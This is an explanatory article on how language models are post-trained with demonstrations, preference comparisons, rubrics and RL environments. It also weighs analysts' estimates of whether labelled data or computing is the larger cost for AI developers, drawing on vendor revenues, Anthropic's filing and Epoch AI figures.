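# Labelled fine-tuning data: what AI developers spend on it, why it is not scraped, and who supplies it

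## How a language model is trained, and what data each stage uses

A large language model is the AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and produces more text, which it learns to do from examples. By volume, nearly all of these are web pages, books and computer code that the developer gathered in bulk, mostly by scraping (copying automatically from websites) and mostly without paying the authors. The rest includes labelled data, which people make to order for training, such as sample answers, judgments of which of two answers is better, marking schemes and practice tasks. Developers also call it fine-tuning data, after one of the training steps that use it. An industry of specialised suppliers makes it. Analysts disagree about whether labelled data, computing or scraped text is a model's most expensive input.

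Language models are trained in two stages. Pre-training uses scraped text to give the model a general command of language and facts. Post-training is everything after that, and turns the model into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out work. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the term "post-training" to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public when it released GPT-4 in 2023.

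### Pre-training

In pre-training, the model predicts each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the tokens before it. Suppose the scraped text includes a lease with the sentence "The tenant shall pay the rent on the first day of each month." Given everything up to "each", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The next token in the lease is "month", so the training program calculates a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to "month". The penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. The program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make "month" slightly more likely after the same text.

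*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the goal as making this sum as large as possible, on average, over all the texts in the collection:

log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of one text in order, and each term is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a token, given the tokens before it. The average penalty per token is the pre-training loss. Developers measure it on text they kept out of training, and a lower loss means better prediction.

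Nobody has to label data for pre-training, because the correct answer to each prediction is the next word in the text. This is true even of text written for other purposes, such as a lease. Pre-training can therefore use trillions of tokens.

Pre-training produces a base model, which only continues text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers new to the subject, points out that models do not follow instructions after pre-training alone. Given the prompt "Review this contract and tell me what to change before I sign", a base model may well continue with a second request or the rest of an email, because that is the kind of text that follows such a sentence on the web.

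### Post-training, followed through one request

That request might come from the owner of a small firm who has a twenty-page agreement with a software supplier. Clause 9 renews the agreement for another year unless the customer gives notice 90 days before it ends. Clause 14 limits the supplier's liability to one month's fees. A good answer would point out both clauses. Four kinds of labelled data could help a model give such an answer, and a lawyer working for the developer would produce something different for each.

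The simplest is a demonstration. The lawyer reads the agreement and writes the one-page answer the model should have given. It explains the two clauses, works out the last date for giving notice, and proposes wording for a liability limit of twelve months' fees. The developer then trains the model on the request and the answer together. The arithmetic is the same as in pre-training, except that the penalty covers only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to produce replies like the lawyer's but not requests. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, needs far less text than pre-training. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) gives the usual range as thousands to millions of examples.

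Writing a page like that takes a lawyer an hour or more. Judging one is quicker, which is the idea behind preference data. The model writes two answers to the same request. Answer A flags the liability clause and suggests new wording, while Answer B summarises all twenty pages accurately but misses both problems. The lawyer marks A as better and may add a sentence explaining why. Annotators at Surge AI, which sells labelled data, compare responses to the same question, record the better one and explain their choice, according to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private technology companies.

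The developer uses many such verdicts to train a second model, the reward model, which reads an answer and returns a score. The link between scores and verdicts is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

In this formula, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The formula converts the gap of 1.5 into a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.223), or about 82%, that a person would prefer A. The lawyer did prefer A, so the penalty is small, 0.20 on the same logarithmic scale as before. If the lawyer had chosen B, which the reward model gave a probability of only 18%, the penalty would have been 1.70, and training would have made a much larger adjustment, moving the two scores towards each other. The probability depends only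 on the gap, so adding ten to both scores would leave it at 82%. A reward model's score therefore has meaning only in comparison with another score.

The language model then writes an answer, the reward model scores it in the lawyer's place, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it learns to copy answers someone else wrote. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 set the pattern of training on demonstrations, then training a reward model, then using RL. A later method, direct preference optimization, leaves out the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons.

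*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a research project on two small IBM models. The team used 4.4 million examples (4.6 billion tokens) for supervised fine-tuning, then about 169,000 prompts for RL against a reward model, and finally about 1,000 preference pairs. All the fine-tuning text amounts to less than half a percent of one trillion tokens. These counts are a poor measure of human labour, because many of the examples developers use are now synthetic data, meaning that models wrote them.

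A preference verdict is limited because it reduces everything the lawyer noticed to one bit. People who judge quickly may also reward the wrong things. According to Contrary Research, Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, has complained that voters on a popular public leaderboard favour neat formatting and emojis over checked facts. Chen has a commercial interest in saying so, since he sells more careful judgement, but the problem is real in contract review, where a confident, well-laid-out answer can miss clause 9.

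In a rubric, the lawyer lists what to look for in an answer. The rubric for this request might give three points for spotting that clause 14 limits liability to one month's fees, two for proposing replacement wording, two for stating the correct last date for notice and one for language that a business owner can follow. It might also take off three points for citing a clause that is not in the agreement. The lawyer writes the rubric once, and a grading model can then use it to score thousands of answers, criterion by criterion. An answer that lacks only the notice date gets six points out of eight, so its reward in RL is 0.75. Lambert notes that current RL relies heavily on model graders wherever no program can check the result.

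When work can be checked automatically, the lawyer produces a task with a verifier, a program that tests whether the job is done. "Review this contract" is too open-ended for such a check, so the lawyer makes the task more specific. The model gets access to a simulated office containing a folder of forty supplier agreements and an empty spreadsheet. It must find every agreement that renews automatically before 31 March and enter the supplier's name, the notice deadline and the liability limit for each. The lawyer prepares the agreements and the answer key, and a programmer writes a script that compares the spreadsheet with the key. The simulated office, its tasks and the verifier make up an RL environment.

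A common way to train on such a task is to have the model attempt it several times and compare the attempts. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. Each pass earns 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above the average and the six failures are 0.25 below it, so the program makes the steps of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failed attempts less probable. (The usual version of the method, group relative policy optimization, also rescales these differences.) If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. A task is therefore useful only while the model sometimes passes it and sometimes fails, and a task that worked well for one generation of models may be useless for the next.

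### How post-training grew after 2024

For a long time post-training was a small last step. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most language models used about 100 times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. This changed around September 2024, when OpenAI presented o1, the first well-known reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Developers train it to do this well through RL, which at first mostly used mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers.

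This new kind of training greatly reduced the pre-training needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round figures for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI built mainly by enlarging pre-training. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, a model that spent the same $2 million on post-training with the reasoning methods could match its performance with only $20 million of pre-training. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

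Comparing OpenAI's models comes close to a controlled test of post-training. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and AI, reports that OpenAI built o1, its successor o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and credits 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training alone. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) relates figures that fit this account, published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pre-training loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below the reasoning models o1 and o3.

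Early RL runs used little computing compared with pre-training. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek spent 100,000 chip-hours on RL for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75% of the computing used to pre-train it. But RL computing rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok-3 and Grok-4. Lambert reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. The share for pre-training falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while the share for post-training and RL rises from 5% to 55%. SemiAnalysis is an outside firm, and its figures for the later quarters are estimates, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

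Pre-training is still improving even though its share has fallen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's data that the company's loss has dropped about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Not every developer has followed the leaders, either. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that received only light post-training because pre-training took up most of the available time on the chips, and it calls the model a preliminary release. The best split may depend on a model's size. In experiments with very small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the ideal share of computing for RL rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Leading models are vastly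 larger, and no one knows whether the trend continues that far.

RL also uses chips less efficiently. When Epoch AI converts computation into dollars, it assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5–20% in RL, where much of the work is generating attempts one token at a time. The same amount of computation therefore costs more in RL, so comparing computation alone understates what RL costs.

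RL requires a large supply of tasks. In one day of a Microsoft training run that Lambert cites, models made a million attempts at tasks, and the median attempt at a software-engineering task lasted 93 minutes. Scraped text does not include the simulated offices and answer keys that such training uses, and tasks stop being useful as models improve, so a developer that wants more RL has to keep finding new ones. Tasks in fields such as law and medicine also need rubrics, because a program can check only part of the work. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI took post-training as far as it could on the fairly small model behind GPT-5, because going further would have required either post-training data that it did not have or more experiments than it had the time and computing power to run. Epoch also suspects that the growth of RL is limited partly by how fast people can build environments for it.

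Suppliers have followed the demand for reinforcement learning (RL) environments. Surge AI used to sell mostly labelled datasets and comparisons. By September 2025 it had set up a separate organisation to build RL environments, and by August 2026 it was marketing them as its biggest product, according to Contrary Research.

Labelled data, computing and scraped text are the three large inputs, and analysts disagree about which costs developers the most. Some say labelled data now costs more than the computing in the final training run, which produces the released model. Others count everything a company spends and conclude that computing costs far more. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Still others say the largest cost is the scraped text, which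 is missing from the accounts because developers have not paid most of the people who wrote it.

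## The case that labelled data costs more than computing

The fullest argument that labelled data costs more than computing is Zhu and Kang's 2025 blog post, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They argue that high-quality human data is now the largest marginal cost of training a leading model. Their marginal cost of computing covers only the final training run, not earlier research or data-centre construction. Daniel Kang, an assistant professor of computing and data science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, has no obvious financial interest in the answer.

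Zhu and Kang calculate that the estimated revenue of the major data vendors in 2024 was about 3.1 times the publicly reported cost of the computing that trained the year's leading models. The vendors, which include Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, recruit people and sell their work to AI developers, so their revenue is used as a measure of what the industry spends on labelling. The models named in the post are Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 2.

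The text of the post gives the ratio but not the totals, though other reports suggest their size. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), an investigation for The Verge, puts 2024 revenue at $870 million for Scale AI and more than $1 billion for Surge AI. Dividing the combined $1.9 billion by the ratio of 3.1 gives roughly $600 million for computing, or about $100 million for each of the six models. The vendor figures are uncertain. SemiAnalysis puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, which would raise the ratio.

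Zhu and Kang also found that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. The whole market cannot have grown that much. If vendors took in $1.9 billion in 2024, 88-fold growth would put their 2023 revenue at only about $20 million. Yet in early 2024 Scale AI was already worth nearly $14 billion and was asking Mercor for 1,200 software engineers at once. Zhu and Kang attribute the 88-fold increase largely to Mercor, whose annualised revenue reportedly grew from $1 million to $100 million faster than any previous company's, and they do not expect such growth to last.

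### Two projects worked through

The post also covers two individual projects whose developers published both their computing costs and the number of examples they used. One is MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax that, according to Zhu and Kang, matches or beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on benchmarks. MiniMax used about 140,000 examples for RL and spent about $500,000 on computing. Zhu and Kang assume that a person would charge $100 to produce one example. At that rate, the examples would cost about $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing.

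The second project, SkyRL-SQL, trained a model to turn ordinary questions into database queries and to correct its own mistakes over several attempts. The same calculation shows an even larger gap between the cost of labelled data and the cost of computing.

| | MiniMax-M1 | SkyRL-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 140,000 | 600 |
| Assumed price per example | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of labelled data | $14 million | $60,000 |
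| Cost of computing | $500,000 | $360 |
| Data to computing | 28 to 1 | 167 to 1 |
| The same at $10 per example | 2.8 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Price per example at which the two costs are equal | $3.57 | $0.60 |

The paper points out that data would still cost more than computing if the price it uses per example were ten times too high. As the last row shows, an example for MiniMax-M1 would have to cost less than $4 before computing cost more than data.

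The $14 million, however, is an estimate of what the data would have cost if people had written every example. MiniMax did not publish what it paid for data, and developers can also take examples from another model's output. In both cases, the computing figure covers only one stage of post-training. MiniMax spent the $500,000 on the RL stage, after it had already pre-trained the underlying model, and $360 would not be enough to pre-train a useful language model.

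### What developers pay for a task

$100 is a low price for much of what developers now buy. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build RL environments. They heard that tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and that rare software-engineering tasks cost $20,000. A task sold exclusively to one developer costs four to five times as much as one the vendor may sell to several.

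Prices for the best coding tasks seem to have risen since. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers pay more than $5,000 for a single decent task. Chinese developers pay less, but still more than the assumed $100. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (硅星人Pro, 2026), an article on China's data companies, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour in an app, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of someone doing a piece of office work.

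These prices reflect the hours each item takes. People who write rubrics told Dzieza and Field that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on one, and people in the data industry said that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics per training run. Kan and colleagues put Mercor's average pay above $100 an hour. At $100 an hour, 10,000 rubrics of ten hours each would cost $10 million in pay, and 100,000 would cost $100 million, before the vendor's margin. On the rough reconstruction above, $100 million is about what the computing for one leading model's final run cost in 2024. Final runs have grown since then, and ten hours may not be the average, but developers also order other data besides rubrics.

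Whether labour or computing costs more depends on the task. According to Kan and colleagues, Mechanize, a start-up that sells coding tasks, expects an engineer on more than $400,000 a year to finish one good task a week, which is roughly $8,000 of salary per task. Mechanize also estimates that training on a task uses about $2,400 of computing. Barber and Denain cite this figure to show that a cheap, badly made task can waste more money in computing than it saves. On these figures, labour costs over three times as much as computing for a Mechanize task, but computing costs more for a task priced at $200 to $2,000. Mechanize benefits if developers think expensive tasks are worth buying. A developer can also spread the cost of a task by using it to train several models.

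### Estimates for the whole industry

Nobody publishes reliable statistics on total spending. Dzieza and Field put it at over $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies, and say the figure comes from rough estimates by investors and industry insiders. Many such people own shares in vendors or work for them, and a large market makes those shares more valuable.

SemiAnalysis analysts expected leading developers' 2026 budgets for RL environments and their tasks to total well over $10 billion, according to *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese summary of a podcast the analysts recorded in July. The firm, which sells research to investors and companies, has good access to developers and some close ties to them. Its article *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* quotes Sholto Douglas, a prominent Anthropic researcher who is the roommate of one of the article's writers. Douglas argues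 that existing training methods could automate office work if developers had enough of the right data, and that the cost of such data is trivial next to the salaries paid for that work. On this view, developers base what they pay for a task on the value of the labour it could replace, so a task can be worth buying even at $10,000.

The largest forecast is Will Depue's in *A Stargate for Data*. He expects developers to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. Depue is an engineer who left OpenAI in the first half of 2026, according to *The Salience of Data*, published by the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives. He starts from about $7 billion a year across all vendors, excluding developers' in-house work, and assumes growth of more than tenfold. Tenfold growth would bring vendors to only $70 billion. Reaching $100 billion from vendors alone would take fourteenfold growth, or nearly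 doubling every year for four years. Depue's forecast also covers spending beyond labelled data, such as licences for private archives and Anthropic's scanning of books.

Depue recommends data companies as an investment and uses the essay to urge developers to treat data as a project on the scale of their data centres. Even so, Depue expects more spending on computing (trillions of dollars) than on data (hundreds of billions). Depue's $7 billion estimate is also lower than the $10 billion that Dzieza and Field reported for the year before, though both estimates are well informed. In-house work may explain part of the difference.

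Figures for individual companies' budgets are scarcer. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. They add that computing will still cost far more. SemiAnalysis believed in January 2026 that OpenAI was spending more on data than Anthropic because OpenAI was training for many purposes at once. For ChatGPT Agent alone, OpenAI had bought hundreds of imitation websites at around $20,000 each, or several million dollars in total.

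An OpenAI forecast is evidence against this case. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, the company expected to spend $500 million on training data in the current year and only $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The forecast is probably out of date, because it appears beside annual revenue of $4 billion, about what OpenAI earned in 2024. If so, OpenAI forecast this decline shortly before RL created a new market for tasks.

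### Why the gap might widen

Zhu and Kang expect data to take a growing share of costs because each generation of chips makes computing cheaper, while expert labour does not get cheaper. A lawyer still needs about as long to read a twenty-page contract, and can earn more elsewhere if a data vendor pays too little. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that live music becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods because a string quartet cannot play any faster.

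Pay has risen. Surge AI's work platform paid around $30 an hour as chatbots took off, according to Dzieza and Field, while Mercor's average passed $100 in 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers by October of that year. Developers have moved from general raters to specialists, so these figures do not track the price of one kind of work over time. But that move is part of the argument, because as models master ordinary tasks, only people with rarer skills can set tasks hard enough to teach them anything.

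The hours per task rise for the same reason. Kan and colleagues write that contractors now spend most of their time making tasks harder, because leading models solve the first version. Depue argues that developers will keep paying as this happens, because a dataset that improves a model by one percentage point may look like poor value when the model can do half of a job, but is worth a great deal if it takes the model from 99% of the job to 100%.

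In late 2025, the reporters Dzieza and Field found that developers were spending more on data than ever, and that progress was coming from datasets made for increasingly specific uses. Kang told them that if models generalised as developers hope, each improvement would instead reduce the need for new human data.

This reasoning has two weak points. First, experts can become faster. Kan and colleagues explain that a model can draft most of a rubric from thousands of screen recordings of people doing similar work, leaving the expert to check it and weight the criteria. Second, developers buy more computing operations as the price of each one falls, so their total bill may not shrink. Even in Zhu and Kang's figures, the cost of computing rose by 30% in a year.

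### What the three-to-one ratio assumes

The ratio uses vendors' revenue as the cost of data for language models. This is close to accurate for Mercor, which earned about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from developers of such models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese article on the company's accounts. It is less accurate for Scale AI, which started out labelling images for self-driving cars and also builds applications and works for governments. Counting all of Scale's revenue therefore overstates the cost of data.

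Work that developers do themselves has the opposite effect, because vendors' revenue doesn't include it. Kan and colleagues report that in May 2026 Meta announced a new organisation in which about 3,000 of its engineers would make RL tasks and environments full-time. Assuming each engineer costs Meta $300,000 a year, the total is $900 million a year.

The two sums also cover different sets of developers and models. Google is one of the vendors' main customers, but none of the six models that Zhu and Kang name is Google's, so the data sum may include Google's spending and the computing sum may omit it. The vendors' revenue also includes sales of data for experiments and for models that were never released, whereas the computing sum includes only the final runs of released models.

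The choice to count only the computing used in the final training run affects the result more than any other. It makes sense when estimating what a second developer would spend to build a similar model. That developer can skip much of the research by learning from the first one's published results which methods work, but still has to pay for a training run and for data. For the company that did the research, the final run is a small part of the computing cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final training runs. If all six models had needed ten times as much computing as their final runs used, computing would have cost about 3.2 times as much as data, instead of data costing 3.1 times as much as computing.

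## The case that computing is the main cost

The case that computing is the main cost depends on counting all the computing developers pay for, which is far more than their final training runs use. For years outsiders could only estimate the totals. Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since published accounts to sell shares, and the journalist Ed Zitron has reported figures from OpenAI's accounts.

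### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits to the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The company spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue was $16.286 billion and the operating loss was $693 million, so operating costs were about $17.0 billion. Computing made up 53% of that, and everything else, from salaries to marketing, came to $8.0 billion.

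The net loss for the half-year was much larger, at $80.7 billion, but most of it was not money Anthropic spent. About $72.4 billion came from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Michael Parekh's *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (2026). Accounting rules treat such a rise as a loss, although no cash leaves the company.

A week later Anthropic added unaudited results for the third quarter. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts that quarter's computing bill at $9.863 billion, more than the bill for the entire first half.

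| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| All other operating costs | $8.0 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Computing as a share of operating costs | 53% | 56% |

Sacra gives no figure for labelled data, but the totals show that Anthropic spent less on it than on computing. Over the nine months, computing cost $18.8 billion and everything else, including labelled data, cost $15.7 billion. The $15.7 billion also includes shares given to employees and $2.0 billion of charges for a scheme that matches donations. Anthropic's adjusted results leave out both, and working back from them suggests that about $10 billion remains for salaries, sales, data and all other costs.

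Part of the third-quarter jump came from higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones. Anthropic would have paid less for the same capacity if it had ordered it earlier.

A more serious objection is that the computing line includes the cost of answering customers. When a law firm pays for Claude to read a contract, Anthropic needs chips to produce the answer, but that work does not train the model and should be left out of the cost of making it. Answering customers is also a large expense for a company whose half-year revenue grew fourteenfold in a year. Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and only 48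 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that the figure then rose to 58 cents. Much of this spending is now closer to a cost of sales than to an investment in a new product.

### Research computing without the customers

Epoch AI has separated three developers' spending on research computing, which covers experiments and training, from their spending on computing to serve customers. The percentages below are shares of each company's operating expenses.

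| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Computing for customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | counted with staff | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
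| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Epoch AI has no separate category for labelled data. Purchases from data vendors probably fall under "other", and work by a developer's own employees under "staff". Even if both categories consisted entirely of data spending, research computing would still cost more at all three companies. The margin is narrow at MiniMax, where staff and other costs total $134 million, against $142 million for research computing. But those costs must also cover researchers, managers and rent, so actual spending on data is much smaller.

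The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their prospectuses. Z.ai's research figure covers only fees to outside computing suppliers and leaves out the hardware that Z.ai owns, so the true sum is somewhat higher.

The Anthropic column is less certain, because Epoch AI built it from reports in The Information, some of which gave the company's own optimistic projections. Epoch AI inferred the $2.7 billion for serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. Anthropic's later filing fits these estimates fairly well, with 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion and computing spending of $4.4 billion in the first nine months. Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for the year would mean that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which is plausible because it spent about $3.4 billion in the next quarter.

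OpenAI is larger, and its costs are known in less detail. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* relays Zitron's figures from the audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified. OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion. Close to half of that spending, roughly $17 billion, went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Some of the $17 billion may have paid for things other than computing, but OpenAI also buys computing from other suppliers. The estimate for all developers' spending on data in 2025, more than $10 billion, is lower than what OpenAI alone paid Microsoft. If OpenAI accounted for a fifth of that $10 billion, data would make up about 6% of its costs.

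### How little of research computing goes on final runs

None of this directly contradicts Zhu and Kang, who compare the cost of labelled data with that of the final training run alone. Both cases can be right if the final run is a small share of research computing. Denain and Wu (2026) measured that share for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

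For the Chinese companies they took total spending from the prospectuses and estimated the cost of each released model's training from the amount of computation it needed:

cost = operations / (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Operations are the individual calculations in the run, peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip achieves in practice. Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ operations on these chips needs about 1.12 million chip-hours, which costs $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. At 10% utilisation, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, the same run costs $5.6 million.

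Because neither the utilisation nor the price is known exactly, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. They also compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, since a developer pays for computing months before a model comes out.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing over about a year | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
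| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs in dollars | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| How many times final-run costs data must reach to equal research computing | 10.4 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

The last row is one divided by the share in the second row. Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1 is below all three figures. If that ratio held at each company, labelled data would cost 30% as much as research computing at OpenAI, 70% at MiniMax and 38% at Z.ai. So even if Zhu and Kang are right about final runs, labelled data would still cost less than research computing at all three companies.

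The remaining 77% to 90% of spending on research computing went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, tests of ideas before a final run, and models that the companies never released. Some of that money went to chips that sat idle while researchers waited between experiments or fixed failed jobs, so a dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run.

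MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three, partly because it includes Hailuo 02, a video model. Denain and Wu estimate that training Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs account for about 12% of research computing, which is a lower bound because the total still includes experiments for Hailuo. The period covered is also unclear, since Denain and Wu give MiniMax's research computing as $141 million over twelve months, while Epoch AI's breakdown gives $142 million over nine. Both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on it in the last quarter of 2024.

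The efficiency of reinforcement learning (RL) is also uncertain. The study's main text gives utilisation as 5% to 20%, but its appendix gives 1% to 10%. The lower range would at least double the cost of the RL part of each run, though RL was a small part of the whole for most models of that period.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this expectation. According to Anthropic, it also collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which would have reduced its need for both experiments and labelled data. Z.ai does not fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Because the comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion about the cause.

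### The same data bill against different totals

Labelled data's share of costs depends heavily on which costs it is measured against. Suppose OpenAI spent $500 million on data in 2024. This is a reasonable assumption because the OpenAI forecast that PC Gamer reported includes the same sum for training data and probably dates from that year. Data would then have cost as much as all of OpenAI's final training runs, equal to a tenth of the $5 billion spent on research computing and about 7% of the total computing bill of roughly $7 billion, which includes serving customers.

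OpenAI would have had to spend $5 billion on data to match its spending on research computing. According to figures Dzieza and Field reported, that is more than twice the combined 2024 revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which also had other large customers.

If developers spend $10 billion a year on data and five of them, including Anthropic, split that equally, each spends $2 billion a year, or $1 billion in six months. In the first half of 2026, that would have been about 11% of Anthropic's spending on computing and about 6% of its operating costs.

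The total includes computing used to serve customers, so comparing the $1 billion with research computing requires one more assumption, about research's share. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, research took about 60% of Anthropic's computing. SemiAnalysis similarly estimates that pre-training, post-training and RL together take 62% at Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. At 60%, Anthropic's research computing in the half-year would cost $5.4 billion, and $1 billion of data would be equal to 19% of that. If final runs took between 10% and 23% of research computing, as at the three companies above, they would have cost $0.5 billion to $1.2 billion.

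| Labelled data compared with | OpenAI, 2024 (assuming $500 million of data) | Anthropic, first half of 2026 (assuming $1 billion of data) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | about equal | 0.8 to 1.9 times as much |
| Research computing | 10% | 19% |
| All computing | 7% | 11% |

The two columns do not show a trend, because they describe different companies and rest on different guesses about data spending. Developers are also unlikely to account for equal shares of the $10 billion, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI spends more than Anthropic. The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in a year. That would be about $500 million in six months, or 6% of its computing spending, though Anthropic buys other data too. Computing is much the larger cost under all of these estimates, even if Anthropic paid twice an equal share, which would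 bring its data spending to 22% of its computing spending.

Data spending is much closer to the cost of final runs. On these assumptions, data could cost somewhat less than Anthropic's final runs or nearly twice as much, so Zhu and Kang's claim remains plausible for a leading developer in 2026. Their ratio of 3.1 looks high for Anthropic, but higher data spending or a cheaper final run could produce it.

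Their MiniMax-M1 comparison changes more when it includes the company's computing for the whole year. The $14 million they estimated for the model's training examples is less than half of what MiniMax spent on final training runs that year and a tenth of what it spent on research computing. M1 was only one of the company's models, so a full year of data made by people would have cost more.

Research computing is the fairer comparison when the data figure comes from vendors' revenue, because that revenue also includes sales of data for experiments. But research computing includes work on pre-training, which uses almost no labelled data. Computing still costs more than data when only post-training is counted. If SemiAnalysis's 55% share for post-training and RL applied to Anthropic's third quarter, that computing would have cost $5.4 billion, over ten times a quarter of the annual data figure.

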